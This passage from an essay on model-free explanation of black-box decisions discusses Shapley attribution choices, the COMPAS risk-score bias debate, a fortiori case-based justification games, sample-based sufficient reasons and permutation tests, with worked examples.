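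Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make a theoretical argument for the same side in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Shapley-based methods "drop" features by filling in substitute values. In the theory behind the popular SHAP software, those values come from people who match the target on the remaining features. Janzing and colleagues argue that they should come from everybody, because we want to know what setting the remaining features does. Parts of SHAP already do this as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is right and the theory wrong, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by following the theory more closely made it worse.

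Even interventional attributions can give poor advice. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes Ruth, a loan applicant whose predicted chance of success is 0.73, just below the bank's threshold. The average prediction is 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values explain why Ruth did slightly better than average, which doesn't help her. The paper instead compares her with applicants who scored at least 0.76.

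Kumar and colleagues give a simpler example. A score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, which is 2 above average, so the attribution to x is +2. She might conclude that raising x further would help, but 2 is already the highest possible score.

An auditor looking for discrimination has a good reason to prefer conditional attribution. Information about a protected feature can leak in through other features, as Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) point out in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*. Lenders that practise *redlining*, for example, use neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. If a program receives neighbourhood but not race, the interventional attribution to race is zero, however closely the two are linked. An audit that relied on this number would clear every program that doesn't receive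 race.

Conditional attribution can detect the leak, but it can't show whether there is anything wrong with it. If north and south stood for two ethnic groups, the method would assign −15 points to the woman's ethnicity even though the program considers only income. It might assign the same −15 if the program's designer had chosen an input because it tracks ethnicity. People may object to both programs, but probably for different reasons. Mase and colleagues accept that an auditor who finds a bias this way must investigate further.

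The two positions are called "true to the model" and "true to the data". *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends interventional attribution for loan applicants and conditional attribution for studying gene expression in a blood cancer, where the aim is to learn about the disease. It also proposes a way to combine the two methods. Choosing by purpose seems right, but an applicant with only a record can directly compute only conditional attributions, which are more useful to an auditor than to her. To estimate the effect of changing an input, she has to assume more, such as the shape of the program's formula, as a regression does.

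### Kumar and colleagues' objections

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", because they see serious problems on both sides.

With conditional attribution, the result depends on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the bank's record also lists each applicant's phone area, which always matches the postcode. Nothing about the program has changed, but the attributions do:

| | Income | Postcode | Phone area |
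|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, without phone area | −35 | −15 | |
| Conditional, with phone area | −30 | −10 | −10 |

The postcode's share shrinks from −15 to −10 because it now splits the credit with its copy. Together the two get −20, a larger share than the postcode got alone. If nine features carried the same information, each would get −3 and look negligible, but together they would get −27. Income, the only feature the program uses, would get −23.

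If a discrimination audit covers race and another feature that is a perfect stand-in for it, an auditor who includes both will find a smaller share for race than one who includes only race. One proposed remedy is to average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a feature that follows from another gets no share. Kumar and colleagues reply that the results then depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes.

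Conditional attribution is also hard to compute. In principle it needs a separate distribution for every subset of features, or 65,536 for 16 features. Cohort Shapley avoids modelling them by averaging over real cases.

Interventional attribution can require impossible inputs, a problem that Mase and colleagues raise. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, in which the third is always the product of the first two. If we change only the third, the input breaks a rule that held throughout the training data. A bank that stores debt, income and the ratio between them would have this problem.

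Another objection applies to both kinds of Shapley value. Suppose the output is x1 × x2, where the two features are independent and each averages zero. For a target with x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets exactly half, as it would if the values were 1 and 1, or 100 and 0.01. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects and can be uninformative about other models. This seems correct, although it's less clear that there is a better way to divide a product.

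### A risk score that doesn't take race

The best-known test case for these ideas is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score for defendants. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), calculates it from a questionnaire and official records, without race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with their race, age, gender, number of prior arrests and whether the charge was a felony. It also recorded whether each defendant was arrested again within two years.

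ProPublica called COMPAS biased. The tool had wrongly rated a larger share of Black defendants as likely to reoffend among those who were not arrested again, and had missed a larger share of White defendants among those who were. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, an article in a journal for probation officers, attributed ProPublica's finding to faulty statistics.

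Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose a tool flags 60 per cent of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. If half of the first group and 40 per cent of the second reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 40 per cent of non-reoffenders in the first group and 27 per cent in the second. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect tool usually can't equalise all these measures at once.

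Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to 5,278 of these defendants, all Black or White. They counted a defendant as predicted to reoffend if the score was in the top six of ten bands. Race raised this prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White one. The table gives the average attributions from their 2021 paper in percentage points, with totals added.

| Feature | White | Black | Gap |
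|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −10.1 | +6.7 | 16.8 |
| Prior arrests | −2.4 | +1.6 | 4.0 |
| Age | −1.8 | +1.2 | 3.0 |
| Felony charge or not | −0.4 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gender | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | −14.8 | +9.8 | 24.6 |

The share of defendants COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend was about 25 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among White defendants, and the method attributes 17 of those points to race. In one-fifth of the orders, race comes first and the method attributes all 25 points to it, including any part that reflects differences in age or prior arrests. The method compares people who match on the other four features only in the fifth of the orders where race comes last, so the 17 points are not the difference between Black and White defendants who are otherwise alike.

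Mase and colleagues then looked at the *residual*, actual reoffending minus predicted reoffending. It is 1 if COMPAS missed someone who reoffended, −1 if it wrongly flagged someone who didn't, and 0 if it was right. The mean effect of race on the residual was −0.036 for Black defendants and +0.054 for White defendants. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less than predicted and White defendants more. Race was associated with actual reoffending in the same direction as with the predictions, but about half as strongly.

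(Mase and colleagues give almost identical figures, −0.035 and +0.054, for the plain average residual in each group. That is probably a mistake. The attributions to all five features should add up to the gap between the plain averages, and they add up to 0.113, not 0.089.)

Learning that a defendant was a woman lowered the expected residual by 0.082, a larger effect than race had for either group. COMPAS therefore overpredicted reoffending by women too.

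### How certain are these numbers?

Mase and colleagues measured uncertainty with a random reweighting called the *Bayesian bootstrap*. An ordinary bootstrap draws cases at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37 per cent of them each time. If it leaves out the target, the narrowest cohort might be empty. The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every case, so that cohort always contains at least the target.

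Under this reweighting, the mean effect of race on the residual stayed clearly negative for Black defendants and clearly positive for White ones, among both men and women. Mase and colleagues also applied the reweighting to a single defendant, the Black man or woman with the most negative effect of race on the residual. They acknowledge that the resulting range doesn't account for their choice of an extreme case.

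The bootstrap shows how much the results might change with a different sample of defendants from the same population. It doesn't cover errors that every such sample would share, such as missing features or badly chosen age groups.

We know without a study that the interventional attribution to race is zero, because COMPAS doesn't receive race. The conditional attributions show that race was associated with the predictions and their errors, given these five features and these groupings. They don't show that the tool used race, or that a Black defendant would have got a lower score if he had been White. Mase and colleagues say that their method doesn't address that counterfactual, and they draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They add that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects.

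Besides age, the general COMPAS score uses 26 questionnaire items. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, could reconstruct only four of them, all about criminal history. They had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. On one questionnaire item, defendants report how hard they find it to get a job above the minimum wage. If Black defendants report difficulty more often, answers like this could carry information about race into the score, but nobody can check that from the published data.

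### Looking for race in the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the formula instead. They assumed that it adds separate terms for age, criminal history and other factors. They also assumed that at most ages, someone in the data has the lowest possible risk on everything except age. If both assumptions hold, the lowest score at each age shows what age alone contributes.

The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the score falls by the same amount for each year of age. Rudin and colleagues instead found that the general score, before conversion into bands, seems to fall by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. They estimated this from 100 people with no known criminal history.

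They subtracted the age curve from everyone's score and trained four kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race. Race hardly helped:

| Typical prediction error | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Rudin and colleagues hypothesise that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history. Later accounts sometimes overstate this hypothesis as a finding of no dependence. Rudin and colleagues also point out that an accurate model of COMPAS that includes race doesn't prove that COMPAS depends on race, since they could always find a model without race that was almost as accurate.

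This is compatible with the cohort Shapley results. Rudin and colleagues ask what race adds once you know a defendant's age and history, whereas cohort Shapley also credits race for what it reveals about age and history when you don't know them.

The age groups probably widen the difference. Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for sorting ages into three broad groups, and Mase and colleagues use the same three. On the reconstructed curve, a 25-year-old scores about 0.87 higher than a 45-year-old because of age alone, but both are in the middle group. Black defendants in these data tend to be younger, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) noted in an earlier version of their paper. Race therefore gives some information about exact age within an age group, so cohort Shapley may credit race with an effect of age.

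The reconstruction has weaknesses too. Its models leave much of the score unexplained, which Rudin and colleagues attribute mainly to the missing questionnaire items. They expected those items to be highly correlated with race, so the small improvement from adding race is informative. But they can't verify their assumptions about the formula without access to it.

The company responded, and Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company said that the formula in its guide was only an informal description and that the guide wasn't the place to discuss how it transforms variables. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that they were right about the curve. The company also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the lowest scores showed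 a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, so the weak dependence they first reported may partly have come from using the wrong variable. Another criticism was that they had left age at first arrest in the models from which they removed age.

Other researchers have trained readable models to imitate COMPAS. Mase and colleagues mention two such studies that found some evidence of racial bias. In one, the researchers did not attribute the bias to COMPAS itself because their model's features differed from COMPAS's inputs. Rudin and colleagues cite another approach, which collects all the models that approximate COMPAS well and finds the ones that depend most and least on race. This gives a range, which is more suitable than a single answer because many different rules could have produced the same record.

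The Broward data are now mainly a historical benchmark. Mase and colleagues call them "likely inadequate" for judging the merits of COMPAS and use them because so many other papers do. Some inputs are missing, and people disagree about whether ProPublica studied the right defendants over the right period. Rudin and colleagues say Broward County officials used a score meant for parole to make pretrial decisions. COMPAS is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a recent study, argues that such tools need continual revalidation because institutions and the people in them change.

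The dispute about unused features hasn't ended either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between interventional and conditional attribution controversial, and computes both kinds.

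## What do similar cases show when they are offered as reasons for the output?

Suppose the bank answers the refused applicant by telling her about another customer. He earned 52,000 a year to her 48,000 and had held his job for eight years to her six. Like her, he had missed one payment, and he owed slightly less than she does. The bank refused him too. If that refusal was right, she has little ground for complaint about her own. But she can't learn from the comparison how the program reached its verdict. The program might have used only her postcode, and the bank could still have made the same comparison.

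Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, reserve the word *justification* for explanations from methods that never access the black box. Such a justification gives the assumptions under which someone could defend the output, without describing what the model did. They use a method that Prakken and Ratsma (2022) introduced in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledged that its explanations can "fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". This standard for explanations is even weaker than that of constructive empiricism, which requires a theory to match every recorded output.

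### The precedent rule

Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have modelled how lawyers argue from precedents. Prakken and Ratsma build on a rule of *a fortiori* reasoning that John Horty formalised for case law. In this kind of reasoning, if something holds in one case, it holds all the more in a stronger one.

The rule needs a direction for every feature. For example, higher income favours approval and larger debts favour refusal. One case is at least as strong as another for an outcome if it is at least as favourable to that outcome on every feature. A precedent *forces* its outcome in any new case that is at least as strong for that outcome. In symbols, a precedent with features F and outcome s forces s for a case with features G if F ≤ₛ G, where ≤ₛ means "no more favourable to s on any feature".

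The refusal of the customer with 52,000 a year forces the applicant's refusal, because she is no better a risk than he was on any feature. If he had missed two payments, his refusal wouldn't force hers, because she missed only one. That would be a *relevant difference*, a feature on which the new case supports the outcome less strongly than the precedent does. Differences in the other direction don't matter, since they only add support for the same outcome.

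Often no precedent forces the outcome. For these cases, Prakken and Ratsma set up a game between two imaginary players, a proponent who defends the black box's output and an opponent who attacks it. The proponent starts by citing a *best precedent* with the same outcome as the current case. A precedent is best if no other precedent with that outcome has only some of its relevant differences from the current case. The opponent can *distinguish* the precedent by pointing to those differences, or cite a counterexample with the opposite outcome.

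The proponent can answer a distinction by claiming that other features, on which the new case is stronger, *compensate* for the differences. To answer a counterexample, the proponent changes the disputed values in the original precedent to those of the new case, and claims that the amended precedent would have had the same outcome. A player who can't move loses. The justification is a winning strategy for the proponent, which contains a reply to every move the opponent could make.

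Lawyers use some of these replies in court. In a trade-secrets example, the plaintiff won the precedent, where the defendant had deceived him to get the secret. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee instead. The opponent points out that there was no deceit in the new case, and the proponent replies that bribery is also a questionable way to get a secret, so it can substitute for deceit.

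### Alice, Bob and Charlie

Peters and colleagues illustrate the game with customers of a telephone company. A black box predicts that Charlie will stay with the company.

| Customer | Received a gift | Came to a recent event | Website logins | High-cost plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | yes | 3 | no | stayed |
| Bob | yes | no | 1 | yes | left |
| Charlie | no | yes | 3 | no | predicted to stay |

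Gifts, events and logins favour staying, and a high-cost plan favours leaving. The proponent cites Alice, who stayed. Charlie has the same values as Alice except that he got no gift, so the opponent distinguishes her case on the gift. The proponent now needs a feature on which Charlie is more likely to stay than Alice, and there isn't one. (The paper's own diagram of the game also counts logins against Charlie, and has his presence at the event compensate, but he and Alice have the same values for both.)

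The rules still allow a reply, because the set of compensating features may be empty. In effect, the proponent says that the missing gift isn't enough to change the outcome.

The opponent can then cite Bob, who left even though he had received a gift. The proponent answers with an amended version of Alice's case, in which she got no gift and stayed. This case has no relevant differences from Charlie's, so the opponent cannot reply and the proponent wins.

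So we can defend the prediction if we assume that Alice would have stayed without the gift. But without the gift, Alice has exactly the same values as Charlie, so this comes close to assuming the prediction itself. The justification may still help a manager at the company, who learns that the comparison with Alice depends entirely on the gift and may know whether gifts keep customers.

### Defending the wrong output

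The proponent can always fall back on an empty compensation, so it has a winning strategy for any output, right or wrong, as long as the record contains a precedent it may cite. Prakken and Ratsma admit that this result is weak when precedents force the opposite outcome. The user then learns only that accepting the output means contradicting a precedent. The existence of a justification is therefore not evidence that the output is right, and the user has to look at what the justification assumes.

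Even a precedent with no relevant differences can be poor evidence. Prakken and Ratsma trained classifiers on real data and checked how often such a precedent supported their predictions. For graduate admissions, it supported 95 per cent of the correct predictions and 69 per cent of the incorrect ones. For telephone customers, the figures were 97 and 94 per cent. If 80 per cent of a classifier's predictions about telephone customers were right, finding such a precedent for one of them would raise the chance that it was right by less than one percentage point.

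The precedents can support both answers because they conflict. A dataset is *inconsistent* if one case got a certain outcome and another case, at least as strong for that outcome, got the opposite. Prakken and Ratsma calculated how many cases they would have to drop from each of three datasets to make it consistent.

| Dataset | Cases | Cases to drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 26 | 0.32% |
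| Telephone customers, stayed or left | 7,032 | 798 | 11.35% |
| Graduate applicants, likely to be admitted or not | 500 | 16 | 3.20% |

The order didn't surprise them. Mushrooms with the same features are usually alike in whether they are poisonous, whereas customers in similar situations want different things.

Dropping awkward precedents would make a justification look stronger than it is. Peters and colleagues object to it for a similar reason, and instead score each precedent for its *authoritativeness*. The relative score is based on all recorded cases at least as strong for the precedent's outcome as the precedent itself, including the precedent. If three out of four of them got that outcome, the score is 0.75. The version they prefer also considers what share of the whole record supports the precedent, so that an obscure case with no conflicting cases doesn't get a perfect score.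 Citing a precedent then means that cases like this usually get this outcome, rather than always.

They tested this on six datasets. One was a sample of 6,000 people from the COMPAS data, labelled by whether they had reoffended. To avoid precedents that force the opposite outcome, they would have had to drop 1,268 people without the scores, but none with them. For 6,000 US Supreme Court cases, the number fell from 1,010 to 7. But the conflicts are still in the record, and the new rule only changes which precedents the players cite. A refused applicant would probably want to hear about the stronger applicants the bank refused and the weaker ones it approved.

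She might also ask why the bank picked this precedent. In Prakken and Ratsma's full datasets, telephone customers had 77 best precedents each on average, and graduate applicants had 106.

### Whose decisions are the precedents?

In those experiments the precedents came from training data, so their outcomes were what really happened, such as what Alice did, rather than what a black box predicted. Peters and colleagues also tried building the record from the black box's own earlier outputs, since the training data may be secret, private or lost. An applicant who has the bank's past verdicts has this second kind of record.

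The two kinds of precedent support different claims. "People like you failed to repay" is a reason for refusing a loan, whereas "We refused people like you" shows at most that the bank is consistent. A program that was wrong about all of those people would have just as many precedents. Peters and colleagues recognise that the record then includes the black box's mistakes, but they count this as an advantage because it brings the justification closer to the system whose outputs need defending. That is reasonable for judging whether the program treats similar people alike, but not for judging whether it was right.

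To test the idea, Peters and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the telephone customers and added its predictions for the other half to a record one at a time. Its average accuracy was 77 per cent. The predicted outcomes conflicted less than the real ones, and they suggest this was because the classifier misclassified exceptional customers, which removed the conflict. A record of outputs may therefore contain fewer conflicts than the behaviour those outputs are supposed to predict.

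### What may compensate for what?

The original game leaves open which features can compensate for which. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025), in *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, require the proponent to give a reason for claiming that one feature compensates for another. In their example, a program labels an incident as terrorism. The proponent defends the label by citing a terrorist attack with five casualties and a simple weapon. The new incident had ten casualties, which favours the label, and a sophisticated weapon, which counts against it. The proponent may argue that the casualties compensate for the weapon, but only if an expert accepts that casualties matter more, perhaps on condition that there are at least four. Other experts can add exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions.

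Experts often haven't written such preferences down, so Peters and colleagues also derive them from data. A simple classifier first produces readable rules, such as one for bombings in a certain period. For the cases that fit each rule, they use SHAP to calculate how important each feature is to the black box. If one set of features is more important than another by a chosen margin, the more important set can compensate for the other.

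SHAP runs the black box on altered inputs, so producing these justifications now requires access to the model. Peters and colleagues want this closer tie to the classifier, and it does make the justifications more relevant to what the black box does. But someone with only a record can't produce them this way.

Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026), in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, used the game to make predictions. They removed empty compensation and played the game once for each outcome. If the proponent could win for only one outcome, they predicted that outcome. If the proponent could win for both or neither, they predicted the outcome that was more common in the data. The table shows how often the proponent could win for both outcomes when the preferences applied only in certain contexts and when they applied everywhere.

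| Dataset | Preferences for certain contexts | General preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate applicants | 12% | 25% |
| Telephone customers | 16% | 81% |
| Terrorist attacks, suicide or not | 12% | 25% |
| COMPAS, reoffended or not | 86% | 97% |

For at least 86 per cent of the people in the COMPAS data, the proponent could win one argument that the person would reoffend and another that the person wouldn't. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might well find it persuasive.

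Justifications were more informative when only one outcome had one. With the context-specific preferences, 14 per cent of the COMPAS cases had a justification for only one outcome. In cross-validation, the game predicted 75 per cent of these cases correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a random forest and 66 per cent for a decision tree. On a separate set of held-out cases, the game and the random forest tied at 73 per cent. An applicant who receives a justification for her refusal therefore has reason to ask whether the bank could have justified an approval in the same way.

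### Reasons that fix the output

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output, which makes it a stronger claim than a precedent. When the model is known, automated reasoning programs can prove that a set of values is sufficient. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, surveys these methods and criticises explanations made without the model for their lack of rigour. For instance, one explanation of a declined loan was equally consistent with an approved loan.

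Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, define a version of abductive explanation for black boxes that needs only a sample of cases. A set of the target's values counts as sufficient if every case in the sample that shares those values got the same output. Testing one candidate set is fast, taking at most 150,000 comparisons for 5,000 cases with 30 yes-or-no features. But a new case can overturn the result.

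Suppose a program approves anyone who has a steady job and low debts, and anyone who has a home and a guarantor. If f1 to f4 stand for these features, the rule is (f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4). The target is 1100, an applicant with a steady job and low debts but no home or guarantor. Anyone who knows the rule can prove that f1 and f2 together are the only sufficient reason for her approval. Someone without the rule might have this sample:

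| Case | Steady job (f1) | Low debts (f2) | Home (f3) | Guarantor (f4) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 (target) | yes | yes | no | no | approved |
| 1110 | yes | yes | yes | no | approved |
| 0101 | no | yes | no | yes | refused |
| 0000 | no | no | no | no | refused |

The program approved both people with steady jobs, so a steady job (f1) alone looks sufficient for approval. If we add 1000, a person the program refused who has a steady job and none of the other advantages, f1 no longer looks sufficient, and the explanation changes to the true reason, f1 with f2.

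Low debts and no guarantor also still look sufficient together, though they aren't, because the program approved everyone in the sample who had both. The new case doesn't rule them out, because that person has large debts. To rule them out, we need another refusal, such as 0100, someone with low debts and nothing else. Both 1000 and 0100 differ from the target in a single feature, so they are the cases to look for under Mill's method of difference. Once the sample includes these two cases, a set of values must include both f1 and f2 to look sufficient.

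The true reason passed the test from the start, since the program approved everyone in the original sample who had both a steady job and low debts. We overlooked it because f1 alone was shorter. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) show in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that if we keep every set that passes, not just the smallest, adding cases to the sample can only remove candidates and never removes a true one. In the example, 10 of the 16 possible sets of the target's values pass at first, 6 after we add 1000, and 4 after we add 0100. Those 4 are f1 with f2 and the three longer sets that contain both, and all 4 fix the output.

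Reasons from a sample can also contradict each other. In the original four cases, large debts alone look sufficient for refusing 0000, and a steady job alone looks sufficient for approving 1100. An applicant with both would have a sufficient reason for each verdict. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both. Amgoud and colleagues proved that no method that works from a sample can always return a reason, keep every reason as short as possible and guarantee that no two reasons conflict.

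Even when the model is known, a reason can be sufficient for an output without being something the model uses. Suppose a program checks only whether people have ever missed a credit-card payment, and approves everyone who hasn't. People without a credit card can't have missed a payment on one, so having no card is also sufficient for approval, although the program doesn't check for it. Cooper and Amgoud call reasons like this superfluous. They prefer a reason that covers more cases, which here is "no missed payment" because it also covers cardholders who paid on time. But if everyone in the sample with a card had missed a payment, the two reasons would cover the same people, and this preference couldn't decide between them.

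The precedent rule can make up for some missing cases if the precedents are the program's own outputs. Suppose we know that a steady job, low debts, a home and a guarantor can never hurt an applicant. Then the approval of 1100 alone proves that f1 and f2 are sufficient together, because every other applicant with both is at least as strong. The refusal of 0101 forces the refusal of 0100, which rules out "low debts and no guarantor" without a new case. Only 1000 remains undecided.

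We can learn this much from four cases only if we assume that each feature pushes the black box's output in one direction. Prakken and Ratsma inferred each feature's direction from its correlation with the outcome, and they note that this can go wrong when features interact. For example, purple might be a sign of an edible mushroom only if the mushroom is large. The rule also can't handle a feature such as blood pressure, where both high and low values may indicate illness.

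### Showing the most similar case

A simpler approach is to show people a similar case without an argument. In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) thought that real cases would convince users who distrusted abstract rules. Choosing the case was difficult because the features that matter can vary from one target to another. For example, a person's blood-alcohol level rises for a while after the last drink and then falls, so an extra half-hour can raise or lower the prediction.

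Their system starts much as LIME does, by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs for altered copies of the target. It treats the size of each coefficient as that feature's importance. It then finds the nearest real case in the training data, using a distance that gives more weight to the important features. The user sees a real person's case, but the system queries the black box to help choose it, so the method isn't model-free.

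Keane and Kenny's *twin systems* take a similar approach. Prakken and Ratsma describe them as pairing a neural network with a more readable system that reasons from cases in the same dataset and takes its feature weights from the network.

The nearest case isn't always the most convincing. Nugent and Cunningham cite Doyle and colleagues, who argued for showing a case between the target and the boundary where the output changes. This is again a fortiori reasoning, because if a man who had drunk less than the target was already over the limit, the target surely is too.

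### The case against examples

Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that designers should generally avoid explaining outputs by similar cases, partly because people seem to dislike such explanations. Binns and colleagues compared four styles of written explanation, and participants judged the case-based style less appropriate and less fair, mainly when they saw several styles side by side. Dodge and his colleagues later got the same result with explanations of a real model's predictions about reoffending. One participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

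In a study by Van der Waa and colleagues, explanations by example seemed to persuade people to follow the system's advice even when it was wrong, and didn't improve their task performance. Explanations by rules had the same faults but slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Keane and Kenny surveyed 1,102 papers on post-hoc explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user testing.

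Prakken and Ratsma reply that the experiments on perceived justice didn't test understanding, and that people may understand case-based explanations better and therefore find them less just. This is speculative, but the participant's complaint gives it some support. If only a little over half of the people identical to a defendant reoffended, the prediction rests on weak evidence, and an explanation that makes this obvious is useful. The finding about wrong advice is more worrying. Nugent and Cunningham cite earlier evidence that cases convince people better than rules in some domains, but an explanation that convinces people of wrong answers is worse than no explanation. Nobody seems to have settled how users respond to the argument game, and in 2026 Peters and colleagues were still calling for a systematic user study.

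Dodge also objects that examples misrepresent most programs. They accurately describe a program that classifies each case by its nearest neighbours, but few programs work that way. As a result, the examples can contradict the prediction they are meant to explain. In 16 per cent of the reoffending study's test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. This problem comes from using real outcomes as precedents. If the precedents were the program's own outputs, identical people would all have the same one, unless the program was random, had changed or used unrecorded information. But that agreement would not show whether the predictions were right.

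Using distance to measure similarity causes two further problems. The same small difference matters more near a cut-off than far from it, and missing features can change which case is nearest. Suppose customer A differs from the applicant by 1,000 in income and 1,000 in debts, B has the same debts but earns 3,000 more, and C has the same income but owes 4,000 more. With both features recorded, A is the nearest. If the record lacks income, B looks identical to the applicant, and if it lacks debts, C does. The a fortiori rule avoids the cut-off problem because it uses directions instead of distances, but a missing feature can still make it give wrong results.

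Dodge's main philosophical objection is that a few examples can't prove a general claim, and that they describe a decision without justifying it. He illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly explained that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". That answer states a fact about banks, whereas "I wanted the money" would explain why he did it, and a justification would have to say why robbing banks was a good thing to do. By this standard, much of what Peters and colleagues call justification doesn't qualify, because a precedent shows that a refusal is consistent with earlier refusals but not that those were justified.

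The dispute matters legally because the European Union's data-protection regulation entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), who quote this requirement in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, argue that computational models of argument are the best way to meet such requirements, partly because people need to be able to contest a decision. They may be right about systems that decide by argument. But when a bank plays the argument game after its program has decided, the result contains no information about the program's logic, so it probably wouldn't meet the requirement by itself.

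Citing similar cases could still help the applicant contest the refusal, because she can take the opponent's role. If the bank cites the man who earned 52,000, she can look for a relevant difference between his case and hers, or for someone the bank approved with a weaker application. Dodge's last objection applies here, because she needs access to other people's cases, which may be unavailable or private. Even without names, a combination of details such as birth date, sex and district can identify someone. Past outputs can serve as precedents when the training data is unavailable, but using them raises the same privacy problem.

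Dodge prefers explanations about the boundary between the two outputs, such as "if you were ten years older, the prediction would change". The applicant would need to query the program to check a statement like that. He also mentions statements about whole groups, such as that 54 per cent of people with no juvenile convictions didn't reoffend. The applicant could work out a similar figure from a record of loans, and the bank could publish it without showing her anyone's file.

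## How can an attribution be checked, and could it show that no feature was used?

Suppose a black box ignores its inputs and returns 1 or 0 based on the toss of a fair coin. Suppose also that the record holds eight cases, one for each combination of three yes-or-no features.

| x1, x2, x3 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

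For the target 000, cohort Shapley gives 1/3 to x1, 1/3 to x2 and −1/6 to x3. In four of the six orders, x1 comes first or second, and narrowing by it raises the average by 1/4. In the other two, x1 comes last, and narrowing by it raises the average from 1/2 to 1. Its share is therefore (4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2) / 6, or 1/3.

The shares must add up to the gap between the target's output of 1 and the average of 1/2, so they can't all be zero. The same is true whenever the record contains both outputs and no other case matches the target on every feature, because the average then lies between 0 and 1 and can't equal the target's output. For such a target, the method cannot produce the result that no feature contributed.

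If we keep the target's output and toss the coin again for the other seven cases, the shares change. Over many repetitions, each feature's share averages 7/48, or about 0.15, in favour of the target's own output rather than zero, because the target belongs to all of its own cohorts and makes up more of each cohort as the cohorts get smaller. Bootstrap intervals don't reveal the problem, since every reweighted record still contains the target.

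Repeated cases help, because with 100 cases of each combination of feature values, the fully narrowed cohort would average 100 tosses instead of one. Its average would typically differ from the overall average by about 5 percentage points, and the shares would add up to about that much. But when records have many features, there are seldom many exact matches.

The eight outputs also happen to fit a rule that returns 1 if at least two of "x1 is 0", "x2 is 0" and "x3 is 1" hold. The attributions would make sense for this rule, since the target has the favourable values of x1 and x2 and the unfavourable value of x3. But eight flips of a fair coin fit some rule of this kind one time in 32, so we need a check that can give different results for the rule and the coin.

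### Shuffling the outputs

A *shuffling test*, which statisticians call a permutation test, estimates how often chance would produce an association as strong as the one we found. We keep the features in place, shuffle the outputs among the cases, and measure the association again.

The output was 1 in three of the four cases with x1 = 0 and in one of the four with x1 = 1, so the mean outputs differ by 0.5. There are 70 ways to arrange four 1s and four 0s among eight cases, and 34 of them give a difference of at least 0.5 in either direction. An association this strong would therefore arise by chance 49 per cent of the time, so we have no good reason to think that x1 mattered.

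The other two features give the same result. An analyst who tried all three and reported only the largest difference should count all 62 arrangements in which at least one difference reaches 0.5.

Eight cases are too few for this test to find much. Even if the outputs matched one feature exactly, 6 of the 70 arrangements would match one of the three features exactly. That is 9 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. A longer record would distinguish the coin from the tidy rule. With ten cases of each combination, the rule would again give a difference of 0.5 for x1, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 67,000 shuffles. The coin would usually give a much smaller difference.

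A positive result shows that a feature is associated with the output, not that the black box used it. In the earlier record of 100 loan applicants, the program approved 40 of the 50 northerners and 10 of the 50 southerners. Shuffling would produce a gap that large about twice in a billion tries, yet the program never received a postcode.

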